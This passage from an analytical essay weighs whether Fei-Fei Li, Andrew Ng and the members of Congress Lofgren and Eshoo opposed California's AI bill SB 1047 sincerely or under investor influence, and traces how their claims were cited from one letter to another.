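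Lovely suggests that Li helped spread a16z's false claims under a more respected name. Li's claim about the kill switch closely resembled one the firm had made four days earlier. But the Chamber of Commerce had complained about the shutdown clause in June, and Li could have misread the clause without an investor's influence.

There is moderate evidence that Li's opposition to SB 1047 was honest, though she had not checked the bill carefully. Her conduct after the veto supports this. She helped to lead Newsom's working group, whose recommendations were far from what a16z had campaigned for, and she endorsed its finding that the evidence of risk from weapons had grown. A sceptic could reply that supporting transparency did not hurt World Labs, because the company was far too small for such rules to apply to it.

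Andrew Ng had been making light of fears about AI for years. In 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. As with Andreessen, this suggests that he meant what he said. But he did not hold his own claims to the scientific standard that he demanded of people who warned about AI. There is moderate evidence that he sincerely believed his claims but did not test them very hard, which would be motivated reasoning if his investments were part of the cause. The strongest reply is that his main argument, that lawmakers should regulate uses instead of models, is familiar in technology policy, and many people without such investments also make it.

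### The members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren asked for strong evidence of harm from weapons but accepted much weaker evidence on misinformation. She also warned, without giving evidence, that companies might leave California or withhold models from it. Casado applied the same double standard, but Lofgren had no investment in AI that would explain hers.

Lovely notes that the eight House Democrats told Newsom in August that the bill required companies to follow NIST guidance, although the legislature had already dropped that requirement. The error would have been easy to catch. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the latest amendments in their letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They kept their opposition but narrowed it, as honest critics usually do when a bill changes.

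Much of the opposition from Congress was also less independent than it looked. The House Democrats cited Li's article, Pelosi cited both Li and the House Democrats, and in OpenAI's letter Kwon then cited Lofgren, Pelosi and the other members. The later warnings partly repeated the earlier ones, including their mistakes, but Newsom could easily have counted all four as separate.

The most likely explanation for Lofgren and Eshoo's opposition is honest doubt combined with a preference for federal action. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few letters written within two weeks. The strongest counterargument is that they represented the districts where many of the companies and their employees were based, so agreeing with the industry was politically convenient. But both also volunteered their support for the bill's whistleblower protections, which Meta, Microsoft and Google had hardly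 mentioned in their own letters.
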